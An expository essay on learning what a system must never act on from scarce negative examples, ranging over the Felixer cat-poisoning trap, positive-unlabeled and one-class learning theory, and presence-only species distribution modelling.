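# Learning what a system must never act on when negative examples are scarce

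## What makes a prohibition hard to learn from examples?

The Felixer is an Australian machine that kills feral cats with nobody present. It stands beside a track or fence, scans the ground in front of it, and squirts poisonous gel onto the flank of a passing cat or fox. The cat licks the gel off its fur and dies, typically within hours. The machine must not fire on the native animals, lambs, pets and people that use the same tracks. Its makers can collect plenty of photographs of cats, but photographs of everything else that might walk past are harder to get, and there tend to be fewest of the rarest animals, which conservationists most want to keep alive. People who train software agents face a similar shortage. If an agent may tidy a company's files but must never delete a legal record, its training data will contain many examples of permitted tidying and few of forbidden deletions, perhaps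 none.

Older Felixers follow a rule that engineers wrote by hand. *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* (Rickards, Read and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera linked to four lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, in a diamond pattern. An animal counts as a target only if it breaks two "activation" beams at once, at about the same distance from the machine. It must not break the top "blocking" beam, as a tall animal would, or break the bottom one for longer than a walking cat's legs do. Its speed between the sensors must also match the average for cats and foxes. The machine fires a gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate) at targets and only photographs other animals. According to DBCA, Western Australia's conservation department, the rule works because cats have a higher shoulder and belly line than many native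 animals of their size, and a different gait. It spares almost all quolls, which are cat-sized marsupials with shorter legs, but in Tasmania it identified Tasmanian devils as targets in 23% of their passes. Newer units pair the lidar with a camera and image-recognition software, according to *Feral cat management tool*, a guide from Australia's Centre for Invasive Species Solutions (CISS). The conservation charity AWC reports that this software learns from a database of images to tell feral cats from local species, so part of the rule now comes from examples.

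The Felixer's protected class consists of the animals and people it must never fire on, and its permitted class consists of feral cats and foxes. A negative example is one that somebody has marked as belonging to the protected class, such as a photograph labelled "koala". The two classes differ in variety as well as in numbers. The permitted class contains two species, while the other animals that walked past the machines in one desert trial came from more than fifty.

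A system can make two kinds of error. Firing on a koala is a wrongful action, which means acting on a member of the protected class. Letting a feral cat walk by is a needless refusal, which means holding back from a member of the permitted class. Either error is easy to eliminate alone, because a Felixer with no gel in it never commits a wrongful action and one that fires at everything never refuses needlessly. It is harder to keep wrongful actions at or near zero while still firing on feral cats. Needless refusals have victims too, since a single feral cat kills about two animals a day, according to Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats*.

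### Scores, thresholds and changed conditions

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes by their attributes. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the textbook case before turning to harder ones. In the textbook case, the training data are a list of examples, each giving an item's attribute values and its class. For a Felixer, the attributes might be an animal's height, leg length and speed, or the pixels of a photograph, and the class would be "target" or "not target". A training algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the listed classes as closely as possible, in the hope that it will also correctly classify animals that were not on the list.

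Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a class. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with a spam filter, where a score of 0.75 means a 75% likelihood that a message is spam. Somebody still has to choose the threshold above which a message goes into the spam folder. Raising it keeps more legitimate messages out of the folder but lets more spam through. Suppose a Felixer scores animals by how cat-like they are, and gives 0.7 to a kangaroo creeping on all fours and 0.6 to a cat in a hurry. Any threshold low enough to hit the cat will then also hit the kangaroo.

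The lidar units have settings that work much like a movable threshold. In the New South Wales desert, Pedler, Read and colleagues (*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, 2024) found that changing from the "conservative" to the "standard" setting roughly doubled the share of passing cats that the machines fired on, from about 20% to about 40%, and raised the share of kangaroos from 0.41% to 2.25%. Some of the spared cats resembled other animals in size and speed. Others moved too fast, or at too awkward an angle, for the gel to land reliably, so not every missed cat is a failure of recognition.

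Setting a threshold sensibly requires knowing how members of the protected class score, and learning that takes negative examples. This knowledge also goes out of date when the data changes between training and use, which is called distribution shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) divides distribution shift into two types. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. In semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes, for instance because a new class has appeared. The paper's example is a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox.

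Something like this happened with the Felixer, which its makers designed for the arid zone. The anthropologist Reardon-Smith (2025) recounts in *The bush turkey among the cats* that when land managers took it to rainforest in Queensland and to Kangaroo Island, off the southern coast, they began to record shots at the wrong animals, including koalas, bush turkeys, wallabies and lambs. The makers responded with the recognition camera. Rangers now generally run a unit in photo-only mode for several months in each new setting, training the software until it stops selecting the wrong species.

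### Three shortages of examples

People speak loosely of having "no negative examples", and the phrase covers three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes only a few protected examples are labelled, and the rest of the data is a large unlabelled pool that mixes protected and unprotected cases. Suppose a clinic must never give a certain drug to people with diabetes. Doctors record the diseases they diagnose, so the clinic has a list of known diabetics but no list of people without the disease. Bekker and Davis point out that diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a patient whose file does not mention it may be healthy or may never have been tested.

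Two quantities describe data like the clinic's. The class prior is the share of the population that belongs to the labelled class, including members without a label. The label frequency, written *c*, is the chance that a member of that class has a label. If 400 of 10,000 patients have diabetes and doctors have diagnosed 300 of them, the class prior is 4% and the label frequency is 75%. The clinic can count only the 300 labels, which make up 3% of its files, the product of the class prior and the label frequency. It would count the same 300 if 600 patients had diabetes and doctors had diagnosed half of them.

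In other cases every example comes from the permitted class, and learning from them is called one-class classification. A babysitter may have a list of foods that a child has eaten without harm, but no list of foods that cause a reaction. Neither peanuts nor plums are on the list, and nothing in the data separates the two. An unlabelled pool, such as a year of the family's shopping receipts, would mix safe and unsafe foods, but it would at least show what sort of food is likely to be in the kitchen. Bekker and Davis distinguish positive-unlabeled learning from one-class learning because only the former uses the unlabelled data in learning.

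A shortage of examples can also stay hidden until the system is in use. Every training example has a label, and the known classes may well include protected ones, but the system can still encounter an unknown class, one that had no examples in training. This happens routinely with software that identifies animals in wildlife photographs. SpeciesNet, a widely used program of this kind, was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species, and *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes it and similar systems as unable to identify a species outside their training data. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) shows that this is dangerous in an ordinary classifier because it divides all the available space among its known classes, and so assigns anything unknown to one of them. If that class is a permitted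 one, the system wrongly acts, possibly on a high score.

The situations differ in what extra effort would achieve. The clinic could test a few hundred undiagnosed patients and get new labels. The babysitter could learn by trial which foods are dangerous only by feeding them to the child, and for many prohibitions the surest way to get a negative example is to do the forbidden thing. The makers of an image recogniser could check every training label twice and be no better prepared for an animal that nobody had photographed. A real system may face all of these problems at once. A Felixer on a new island might have a handful of labelled photographs of a local marsupial and thousands of unsorted ones from trail cameras, and then encounter a visiting bird that appears in neither set.

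The word "positive" is confusing in the technical literature. The two classes of a two-way classifier are conventionally called "positive" and "negative", and in positive-unlabeled learning the positive class is the one that has labels. For the clinic, that class is the diabetics, who are the protected class, so what plain speech calls a negative example is a "positive" in the papers. For the babysitter with the receipts, the positives are the safe foods, which are the permitted class. A reader who always takes "positive" to mean "permitted" will sometimes get a prohibition backwards. "Labeled class" is a safer name, as long as the reader checks whether that class is the protected or the permitted one.

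### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all items that a system classifies correctly, is the most familiar measure of a classifier, but it is a poor guide to whether the classifier respects a prohibition. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 items are protected. A system that acts on every item is right about the 9,990 permitted items and wrong about the 10 protected ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A more cautious system leaves all 10 protected items alone but also holds back needlessly from 100 permitted ones. It is right about 9,900 items, so its accuracy is 99.0%. Accuracy therefore ranks the first system higher, even though it acts on every protected item.

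Google's teaching material for programmers illustrates this with 100 tumours, 9 of which are malignant. A model that finds one of the nine and raises one false alarm is 91% accurate, and so is a model that labels every tumour benign.

The same arithmetic applies during training. An algorithm that minimises total mistakes loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy by ignoring the protected class, and it may gain more than that by fitting the permitted class slightly better. Designers can counter this by weighting wrongful actions more heavily, but they have to decide by how much, and the weighting only works if the training data includes some protected examples.

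It is better to report the two errors separately, each as a share of its own class. The system that spares nothing then has a wrongful-action rate of 100% and a needless-refusal rate of zero, while the cautious one has rates of zero and about 1%. But the wrongful-action rate is calculated only from protected items. With 10 of them, a single mistake moves the rate by ten percentage points, and with none marked, the rate can't be computed directly. Researchers have not always accounted for this. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many algorithms meant for data with labels on only one class had relied on a validation set, the data kept aside for choosing between trained models, with labels on both. Such a set would not exist in the situations these algorithms were designed for.

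### Three methods and their inputs

Presence-only modelling, a method from ecology, scores each place on a map by how well its climate, land use and other conditions suit a species. It uses places where people have recorded the species, together with background points. These points are sampled from the region, whether or not the species is present, to show which conditions are available there. Positive-unlabeled learning uses labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled pool to train a classifier that separates that class from the rest. Open-set recognition uses labelled examples of several known classes, and assigns each new item to one of those classes or labels it "unknown".

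Presence-only modelling and positive-unlabeled learning are closely related. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) classes ecologists' sightings as positive-unlabeled data, because a place with no recorded sighting is unlabelled and may still hold the species. Both methods can work with labels on either class, so they suit both the clinic and the babysitter with the receipts. Open-set recognition addresses the unlisted animal. In the version *Open Horizons* (2025) describes, the classifier also scores how unfamiliar an item is, and assigns the best-matching known class unless that score passes a threshold. An unknown item is not necessarily protected, so whoever deploys the system still has to decide whether it should avoid acting on everything it cannot identify.

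## What can be learned when only one class has examples?

The babysitter who has only a list of safe foods faces the most severe of these shortages. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learning algorithm needs, models this case with a restricted version of its ordinary model. In the ordinary model, which Leslie Valiant published in 1984, a learning algorithm (a "learner") receives items drawn at random from some population, each with its correct label. The learner is given the family of rules that the correct rule belongs to, such as "all intervals", but no advance information about the population. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a rule that misclassifies at most a share ε of the population. Researchers call this PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct".

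Valiant suspected that requiring labeled examples of both classes was asking a lot. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes his remark that, while people may be happy to describe elephants, "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". Natarajan took up the problem in 1987. In this model, the learner receives random members of only one class, but its rule must classify the whole population. Natarajan's theorem also required that the learner never classify a non-member as a member, whereas most later work tolerates a few mistakes of either kind.

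When both classes have labeled examples, a learner can output any rule in the family that agrees with all of them. This strategy works for every family with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that rules in the family can divide up in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, and straight-line boundaries in the plane have one of 3. The strategy fails when only one class has examples. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) points out that the rule "everything belongs to the class" then agrees with every example, no matter how much of the rest of the population it misclassifies.

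### Intervals and straight lines

Some families of classes can still be learned from members alone. Suppose a class consists of every animal whose shoulder height lies between two unknown limits, and the learner has the heights of n members. The natural cautious rule is to use the smallest interval that contains those heights. This rule can leave out members, but it can't accept a non-member, because the true interval must contain the shortest and tallest measured heights and everything between them.

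We can calculate how much of the class this range leaves out by imagining that we measure one more member, for n + 1 in total. Each of them is equally likely to be the shortest, and equally likely to be the tallest. The extra animal falls outside the range of the other n only if it is the shortest or the tallest, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1), or less if there are ties. So the range leaves out 10% of the class on average after measuring 19 animals, and 2% after measuring 99. An unlucky sample leaves out more, but with 99 animals the chance of leaving out more than 5% is only about 4%. The calculation doesn't depend on how heights are distributed. The same argument covers boxes, which set limits on several measurements at once. With d measurements per animal, the smallest box around the n examples leaves out at most 2d/(n + 1) of the class on average.

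Straight-line boundaries are impossible to learn from members alone. Suppose a million points lie around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so any one could be the only outsider. Suppose also that half the population is at the outsider's point and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining points. A learner that receives 1,000 members of the class cannot tell which of the 999,000 or so unseen points is the outsider. If it counts them all as members, it is wrong about half the population, and if it counts them all as outsiders, it wrongly excludes nearly all of the other half. Any mixture of the two does about as badly on average. More examples don't help, because for any number of examples there is a circle with far more points. A learner with ordinary labelled examples would have no trouble, since about half of them would be the outsider.

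Ben-David and colleagues give the general condition, which dates from the late 1980s. A family of rules is learnable from one class exactly when the family of all finite intersections of its rules has a finite VC dimension. Intervals meet this condition because overlapping intervals intersect in another interval. Half-planes do not, because they intersect in polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle and so have infinite VC dimension.

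This is a worst-case result, meaning that no learner works for every possible population, but researchers have found learners that work for half-planes when the population follows, for example, a bell curve. Another option is to let the learner ask questions, as Valiant's original model did. According to *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026), a learner can then learn a half-plane of limited numerical precision from a single member of the class and a moderate number of questions of the form "does this item belong?". This doesn't help the babysitter, but it does help when an expert can answer by looking at the item.

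### It matters which class has the labels

The smallest fit errs in one direction only. Whether that direction is the safe one depends on who supplied the examples.

Suppose the 99 heights belong to cats, and a Felixer fires only on animals within their range. It never fires on an animal outside the cats' true interval, but on average it needlessly spares 2% of cats. Now suppose the 99 heights belong to a protected marsupial, and the machine fires on every animal outside their range. On average, it then shoots 2% of the marsupials. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but when the examples come from the protected class, a range that is too narrow makes the machine fire on animals it should spare.

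Adding a margin on either side of the measured heights would save some marsupials, but the designer can't tell from the sample how wide it needs to be, because the true interval might extend any distance beyond the tallest animal measured. A designer who has only protected examples and insists on ruling out all wrongful actions can only build a machine that never fires. This problem seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because people usually write prohibitions by listing what is forbidden.

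Labels on the permitted class are safer, but only if the learner has the right family of rules. A Felixer may fire on foxes as well as cats. If foxes stand taller than cats, the smallest height interval that covers both also covers every wallaby of a height in between, so the learned rule would wrongly allow firing on those wallabies. The guarantee of no wrongful actions holds when the permitted class really is an interval, but examples from inside the class can't show whether it has a gap.

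### Gold's theorem and Angluin's condition

Natarajan's learner has a limited number of examples, but the same barrier appears in an older result about learners with unlimited time. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who was interested in how children learn to speak, asked when a learner could identify a language from its sentences alone. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the work that followed. A "language" is any set of strings over a finite alphabet, so it could be the set of command sequences that an agent is allowed to run. A "text" is an endless sequence that contains every string in the language and no others. The learner guesses the language after each string, and it succeeds if its guess is correct from some point on and never changes again, though it need not detect that it has reached that point.

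Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a family from positive examples alone if the family contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. A learner that can identify every finite language must, if it sees the same few strings for long enough, guess the language containing only those strings. A teacher presenting the infinite language can wait for that guess, add a new string, and wait again, so the learner never stops changing its guess. Negative examples remove this obstacle, because the learner can guess the infinite language until it sees a string that the guess wrongly includes.

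In 1980, Dana Angluin determined exactly which families of languages can be learned from text, for families in which a computer can decide whether any given string belongs to any given language. A telltale for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the family both contains T and is a proper subset of L. The family is learnable from text exactly when some procedure can list the members of a telltale for each of its languages. The procedure need not indicate when a list is complete.

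Suppose a cleaning robot may enter rooms 1 to k of an endless corridor, for some unknown k. Room k alone is a telltale for that range, because any permitted range that includes room k also includes all the rooms before it. If the family also includes the possibility that every room is permitted, it is no longer learnable, because any finite set of visits also fits some finite range and so can't be a telltale for the whole corridor.

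The telltale guards against guessing too broadly, the mistake that examples from inside the class can never expose. Lange and Zeugmann had shown earlier that always guessing narrowly does not work for some families, which can be learned only by a learner that sometimes guesses too broadly along the way. If the strings are permitted actions, such a learner will eventually get the rule right, but it may allow forbidden actions before then, and nobody can say in general when it has reached the right rule.

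### What a reference sample adds

The circle defeats the learner because the learner has no idea where the rest of the population lies. Lee and colleagues show that a second, unlabelled sample can supply enough of that information, even if it comes from somewhat the wrong population. (Ecologists' background points do a similar job.) Write P(S) for the share of the true population that falls in some set S, and R(S) for the share of the reference population. Their "smoothness" assumption is that, for every set S,

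P(S) ≤ R(S)^(1/q) / σ

for known constants σ, between 0 and 1, and q, which is at least 1. When q is 1, this means that no kind of item is more than 1/σ times as common in the true population as in the reference population. If half the reference items come from the true population and the other half are junk, σ is ½. Junk is allowed, but gaps are not. A year of shopping receipts may include foods that the child will never be offered, but it must include every kind of food that makes up a noticeable part of what the child will be offered.

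Under this assumption, every family with a finite VC dimension V becomes learnable, half-planes included. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the learner needs about

(V + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

labelled examples, and as many reference items.

Treating every reference item as an outsider and minimising the total number of mistakes works if the reference sample matches the true population, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose there are 100 labelled examples and 100 reference items, and one region wholly inside the class holds 10 of the labelled examples and 60 of the reference items because the collectors oversampled it. Including the region produces 60 apparent mistakes and leaving it out produces 10, so minimising mistakes excludes a tenth of the class.

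Lee and colleagues instead start from "pessimistic" error minimisation, their name for a rule of thumb that practitioners already used. Among the rules that include every labelled example, it selects the one that includes the fewest reference items. This method can't exclude the labelled examples in the crowded region, but a single run can still select a bad rule. In their example, the labelled examples fill the range from −1 to 1, the reference items fill the range from −2 to 2, and every rule in the family has a single cut-off, such as "everything up to 1" or "everything from −1 upwards". Both of those rules include all the labelled examples and three quarters of the reference items, so the method can't distinguish between them. If it selects the wrong one, it misclassifies a third of the true population.

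The remedy is to run the procedure again on the reference items that the first rule accepted, and to keep only what both rules accept. Here the second run cuts off the other end and leaves the range from −1 to 1, which is correct whichever rule was the true one. In general the learner makes T runs, where T is (1/εσ)^q. Each run removes at least as many reference items as the next, and no item is removed twice, so the last run removes at most 1/T of the reference items. The true rule was a candidate in that last run and would have removed every outsider still present, so those outsiders make up at most 1/T of the reference sample. By smoothness, this also limits mistakes in the true population.

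ε is a poor measure for a prohibition because, like accuracy, it is a share of the whole population. If protected animals make up 0.1% of the traffic past a Felixer, ε has to be 0.01% to guarantee that the machine fires on no more than a tenth of them. With q equal to 1, the bound is then something like 100 million examples, before multiplying by V. Fewer may be enough, since the bound is only a sufficient number and the known minimum grows only as 1/ε, which would give 10,000 here. Lee and colleagues leave the true figure as an open problem.

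### When the rule must have a fixed form

In the cut-off example, the learner answered with a range rather than one of the single cut-offs it started with. This is sometimes unacceptable, for instance when an inspector has to be able to check one cut-off. Theorists call a learner "proper" if its answer always comes from the original family. Requiring this doesn't change which families are learnable in ordinary PAC learning, but it does when only one class has examples. Which families have proper learners in this setting was an open question until 2026.

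Natarajan had answered this question for learners that may never let in an outsider. As *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) restates the theorem, the family of rules must have a finite VC dimension and be "minimally consistent", which means roughly that every sample has a smallest fit inside the family. Ben-David and colleagues proved that tolerating a few outsiders makes more families learnable, which Natarajan had conjectured it would not. When the learner has no reference sample, their condition is a finite VC dimension plus a property they call uniform exterior separability. This property requires that for any share η, however small, there is a number M that works for every sample. That means one can list M rules from the family that all include the sample, with no item outside the smallest fit appearing in more than a share η of them. The learner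 then picks a rule from the list at random.

Their counterexample to the conjecture can be restated with doors. Suppose the possible rules allow a guard to open only door 1, only door 2, or doors 1 and 2 plus exactly one other. The guard has seen people use doors 1 and 2 many times each, and no other door. No possible rule allows just those two doors, so the guard adds a third at random from the N others, where N is large. Any particular forbidden door has at most a 1/N chance of being chosen, so the expected error is tiny and the theorem is satisfied, but the resulting rule almost certainly allows the guard to open a forbidden door.

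Some families can be learned only with randomness. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) proved in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether a learner without randomness can learn one particular family, defined on a very large infinite set. They also give a complete characterisation of which families such learners can learn when the items in the domain can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

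### Two practical answers

One-class classification replaces the reference sample with an assumption that items unlike the examples should be refused. Some versions estimate how densely the examples lie in each region and accept an item only where the density is high enough. Others draw the tightest boundary, such as a sphere, that encloses most of the examples. A designer can set the threshold so that, say, 5% of a new batch of examples fall outside it, which fixes the rate of needless refusals at about 5%. The rate of wrongful actions can't be checked this way because there are no examples of items the system should refuse.

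The assumption concerns where the missing class lies. The tightest boundary is the best choice if outsiders are spread evenly over the space of measurements, because the number that get in is then proportional to the size of the region. But if the protected animals are nearly the same size and shape as cats, they will sit inside the boundary however tight it is. Whether outsiders are spread evenly also depends on the choice of measurements, since animals spread evenly by weight are not spread evenly by the logarithm of weight. Similarly, a babysitter who judges peanuts and plums by size and colour has unknowingly made an assumption about allergies.

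Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, made a different proposal in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Taylor imagines a machine that builds burritos atom by atom after studying burritos that people have made. It learns a probability distribution b over possible burritos, and drawing one at random from b should be about as safe as ordinary cooking. But the machine may be able to build only some of these burritos. If all of those contain dangerous nanomachines, restricting b to what the machine can build guarantees a dangerous burrito, even though such burritos were extremely unlikely under b.

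Taylor's remedy is to limit how far the machine's distribution, f, may depart from b. The departure, in "bits of unnaturalness", is the base-2 logarithm of the largest ratio f(x)/b(x) over all burritos x. If one natural burrito in 1,000 is buildable, restricting b to the buildable ones makes each of them 1,000 times as likely, which is about 10 bits. With k bits, no burrito is more than 2^k times as likely under f as under b, so the expected harm is at most 2^k times that of a natural burrito, for any non-negative measure of harm. If natural burritos do one unit of harm per million, the expected harm at 10 bits is at most about one unit per thousand.

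This approach assumes nothing about what the bad burritos look like, only that they are rare among natural ones in proportion to the harm they do. It also addresses how a system chooses among acceptable items, which a one-class boundary leaves open. A system that searches the accepted region for the cheapest burrito may find the one bad item in it. However, the learned distribution b has to be accurate about very rare burritos, and a finite set of examples provides the least information about those.

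Taylor also notes that any new way of making burritos gives results that were improbable under the old way, so a strict limit could paralyse the machine even when the new way is harmless. Repetition is a worse problem, because if the machine draws 100 burritos independently at one bit each, the batch has 100 bits, and a bound of 2^100 times the natural harm is worthless. Taylor tentatively suggests limiting the unnaturalness of the process that chooses f, as well as that of f itself.

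## How do ecologists map a species from sightings alone?

Ecologists often have examples of only one class, because much of what they know about where a species lives comes from people who happened to see it. A reference sample is easy to get, since every place on a map has a climate, an elevation and a distance to the nearest road, whether or not anyone has looked for the species there. The resulting maps help people choose areas to protect and plan infrastructure (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026, *SAGE*). A land manager might likewise use a map of koalas to decide where a Felixer may stand.

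### Sightings and surveys

Presence-only records list places where somebody found a species, with no reliable information about where it was absent. They come from museum collections, wildlife atlases and, increasingly, phone apps. Warton and Shepherd (2010), in *Poisson Point Process Models Solve the "Pseudo-Absence Problem" for Presence-Only Data*, use 721 reports of one tree species, *Angophora costata*, which park rangers made over 35 years across 86,000 square kilometres west of Sydney. The tree also grows in places where no ranger reported it.

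In a planned survey, by contrast, an ecologist visits chosen plots and records which species are there and which are not. Surveys are expensive, and a rare species turns up in few plots. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (Fithian, Elith and colleagues, 2014) used more than 32,000 survey plots for 36 eucalypt species in southeastern Australia, yet four of the species appeared in fewer than 20 plots.

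A place without a sighting may be unsuitable for the species, or nobody may have gone there. *OCELOT* (van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the count is zero in both cases. Most places are unvisited. Fewer than 7% of the Earth's 5-kilometre grid cells contain a record of any species, according to figures that Arens and colleagues cite. Visits are also very uneven. When van Merriënboer and colleagues sorted about two billion records into cells roughly 10 metres wide, at least half of the occupied cells held a single record, while the busiest held 557,649.

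### From sightings to a map

The modeller first chooses environmental variables that might matter to the species, such as rainfall, winter temperature, soil and slope, and looks up their values at each sighting. These values alone are weak evidence of what the species prefers. If 80% of koala sightings are in woodland, koalas may prefer woodland, or woodland may simply cover 80% of the region.

To find out which it is, the modeller places many background points across the region, at random or on a grid, and looks up the same variables there. Valavi, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of presence-only species distribution models*, increased the number of points until the accuracy of their test maps stopped changing much, and settled on 50,000 per region.

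The best-known way to combine the two sets of points is Maxent, short for "maximum entropy", which Phillips, Dudík and Schapire, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Species Distribution Modeling*, proposed in 2004. Maxent gives each cell of the map a share of the species' sightings, with all the shares adding up to 1. Many different assignments would fit the data. Maxent considers only those in which the average of each variable matches its average at the real sightings, and from these it selects the most even one. (Entropy is a measure of evenness.)

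Suppose a region has 100 cells, of which 50 are woodland and 50 are open, and 80% of the sightings are in woodland. The woodland cells must then share 80% between them. The most even way to do this gives each woodland cell 1.6% and each open cell 0.4%. Any other split would favour some woodland cells over others with no evidence for doing so. With more variables, the solution always has the form

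p(s) = exp(βx(s)) / (sum of exp(βx) over all cells),

where x(s) stands for the variables at place s and β for the weights that Maxent fits. In the example x is 1 for woodland and 0 for open country, and β is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, because a woodland cell scores four times as high as an open one. The standard software also adds squares, products and step functions of the variables, so that a species can prefer, say, middling rainfall. It penalises large weights to stop a few odd sightings from distorting the map.

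The result is a map of relative suitability, which Phillips, Dudik and Schapire, in *Maximum entropy modeling of species geographic distributions*, distinguish from a map of the probability that the species is present. If a cell scores 1.6% and somebody reports one more koala from the region, there is a 1.6% chance that the report comes from that cell. This is different from the chance that the cell contains a koala. The score also depends on the size of the cells. If the modeller cut every cell into quarters, each quarter of a woodland cell would score 0.4%, even though the koalas' distribution had not changed.

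### What the Poisson process adds

Maxent describes where sightings fall, but it has no account of how many animals there are or how they come to be seen. A Poisson point process supplies one. It gives each place an intensity λ(s), the expected number of individuals per square kilometre, and treats the number in any area as a random count whose average is the intensity times the area. Counts in separate areas are independent. The usual model sets

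λ(s) = exp(α + βx(s)),

so that α fixes how common the species is overall and β fixes how its numbers vary with the environment.

This gives a well-defined probability of presence. The chance that an area of A square kilometres contains at least one individual is 1 − exp(−λA). At half a koala per square kilometre, this is 39% for one square kilometre, 86% for four, and 0.5% for a single hectare. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Finite-Sample Equivalence in Statistical Models for Presence-Only Data*, object to maps that show a "probability of occurrence" without stating the plot size, because the same land could appear nearly empty or nearly full depending on the size chosen.

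Maxent and the Poisson model start differently but produce the same map. Fithian and Hastie prove that they give exactly the same β when they use the same sightings and background points. The Poisson model then multiplies Maxent's shares by the number of sightings, so with 300 sightings the fitted intensities add up to 300 over the region. That total is only the number of records in the file, though it can look like an estimate of the population.

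Many ecologists have instead used logistic regression, a standard classification method, to separate sightings from background points. Warton and Shepherd prove that its estimate of β approaches the Poisson value as the number of background points grows, even though the method treats those points as places without the species (the older name for them is "pseudo-absences"). The intercept does not converge, and the fitted probability that any given point is a sighting falls towards zero as background points are added, so that probability has no ecological meaning. With a limited number of background points, the two methods can also give noticeably different values of β if the true relationship does not have the assumed form. Fithian and Hastie show that giving each background point a very large weight removes this difference.

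So the background points serve to add up exp(βx) over the map, and the three methods estimate the same quantity in different ways. If a modeller runs all three and gets similar maps, the agreement doesn't confirm anything about the species, because any fault in the sightings affects all three alike.

### What the sightings cannot determine

People see and report only some of the animals or plants that exist. Write b(s) for the chance that somebody records an individual living at s, which is a label frequency that varies from place to place. Suppose it depends on variables z, such as distance to a road:

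b(s) = exp(γ + δz(s)).

The intensity of sightings is the intensity of the species multiplied by this chance:

λ(s)b(s) = exp(α + βx(s) + γ + δz(s)).

The model can only be fitted to the left-hand side, where α and γ appear only as the sum α + γ. Adding ln 2 to α doubles the population and subtracting ln 2 from γ halves the chance of recording each individual, so doing both leaves the distribution of sightings unchanged. For example, a thousand koalas with a 5% chance each of being reported and two thousand with a 2.5% chance both give 50 reports on average, in the same kinds of places. Collecting more reports doesn't help distinguish the two cases. Sightings alone therefore can't determine abundance, which is needed to calculate the probability of presence.

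The pattern across the map is more reliable, as long as x and z are different variables. Fithian and Hastie use the example of koalas, whose recorded sightings cluster around roads and towns. If koalas respond only to elevation and observers respond only to roads, the model can estimate both effects, and the map of koalas by elevation is sound.

But koalas may respond to roads as well. Then x and z are the same variable, the exponent becomes (α + γ) + (β + δ)x, and only the sum β + δ can be estimated. Suppose there are ten times as many sightings per square kilometre beside roads as in roadless country. Koalas might be equally common in both, with people ten times as likely to report one beside a road. Or koalas might be only a third as common beside roads, with people 30 times as likely to report them there. An uncorrected map gives the roadless country a tenth of the roadside score in both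 cases. In the second case, koalas are three times as common in the roadless country, so a manager who sent machines where the map scored lowest would send them where koalas are more common.

This problem can arise even when the variables are not identical. Most people in southeastern Australia live near the coast, and many aspects of the climate also change with distance from the coast. Fithian and colleagues estimate that the chance of a tree entering the records falls by a factor of 10,000, from about 3 in 1,000 near Sydney to about 3 in 10 million in the rugged inland. The daily temperature range follows almost the same geographic pattern. With only sightings, a model can hardly distinguish a tree poorly suited to the inland climate from one that few people go inland to record.

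### Corrections and what they assume

The simplest correction is to include z in the model and then draw the map as if recording effort were the same everywhere. This assumes that the modeller knows what drives the effort, has the right formula for it, and has chosen variables that do not also affect where the species lives. If the formula lacks a term, a correlated climate variable can absorb the missing effect and make the map wrong in a way that is hard to notice.

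Another approach, the target-group background, takes background points only from places where people have recorded some species of the same general kind. For koalas, these might be all places with a mammal record. If observers spread their effort in the same way for every mammal, the effort cancels. Write e(s) for the shared effort and λₖ(s) for the intensity of species k. The share of mammal records at s that belong to koalas is then

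λ_koala(s)e(s) / (sum of λₖ(s)e(s) over all mammals) = λ_koala(s) / (sum of λₖ(s) over all mammals).

Suppose the roadside has 40 koala records out of 400 mammal records, and the roadless country has 4 out of 40. Koalas make up 10% of the mammal records in both places, so the tenfold difference in visits no longer affects the comparison.

This quantity also depends on the other mammals. If they became twice as common in one place while the number of koalas stayed the same, the koala share there would fall from 10% to about 5%. Van Merriënboer and colleagues acknowledge that a middling site in a species-poor region can therefore score higher than a better site in a species-rich rainforest. They also derive the error that remains when observers treat species differently. On the logarithmic scale, this error is the difference between the effort spent on the species and the average effort spent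 on the group at that place. If drivers stop for koalas but not for bandicoots, koalas will still appear to prefer areas near roads.

The usual version of the method samples equally from every cell with at least one record of the group. According to Fithian and colleagues, this removes places that nobody visits but doesn't correct for people visiting some places far more than others. It also can't distinguish a place that people can't reach from one where the whole group is scarce.

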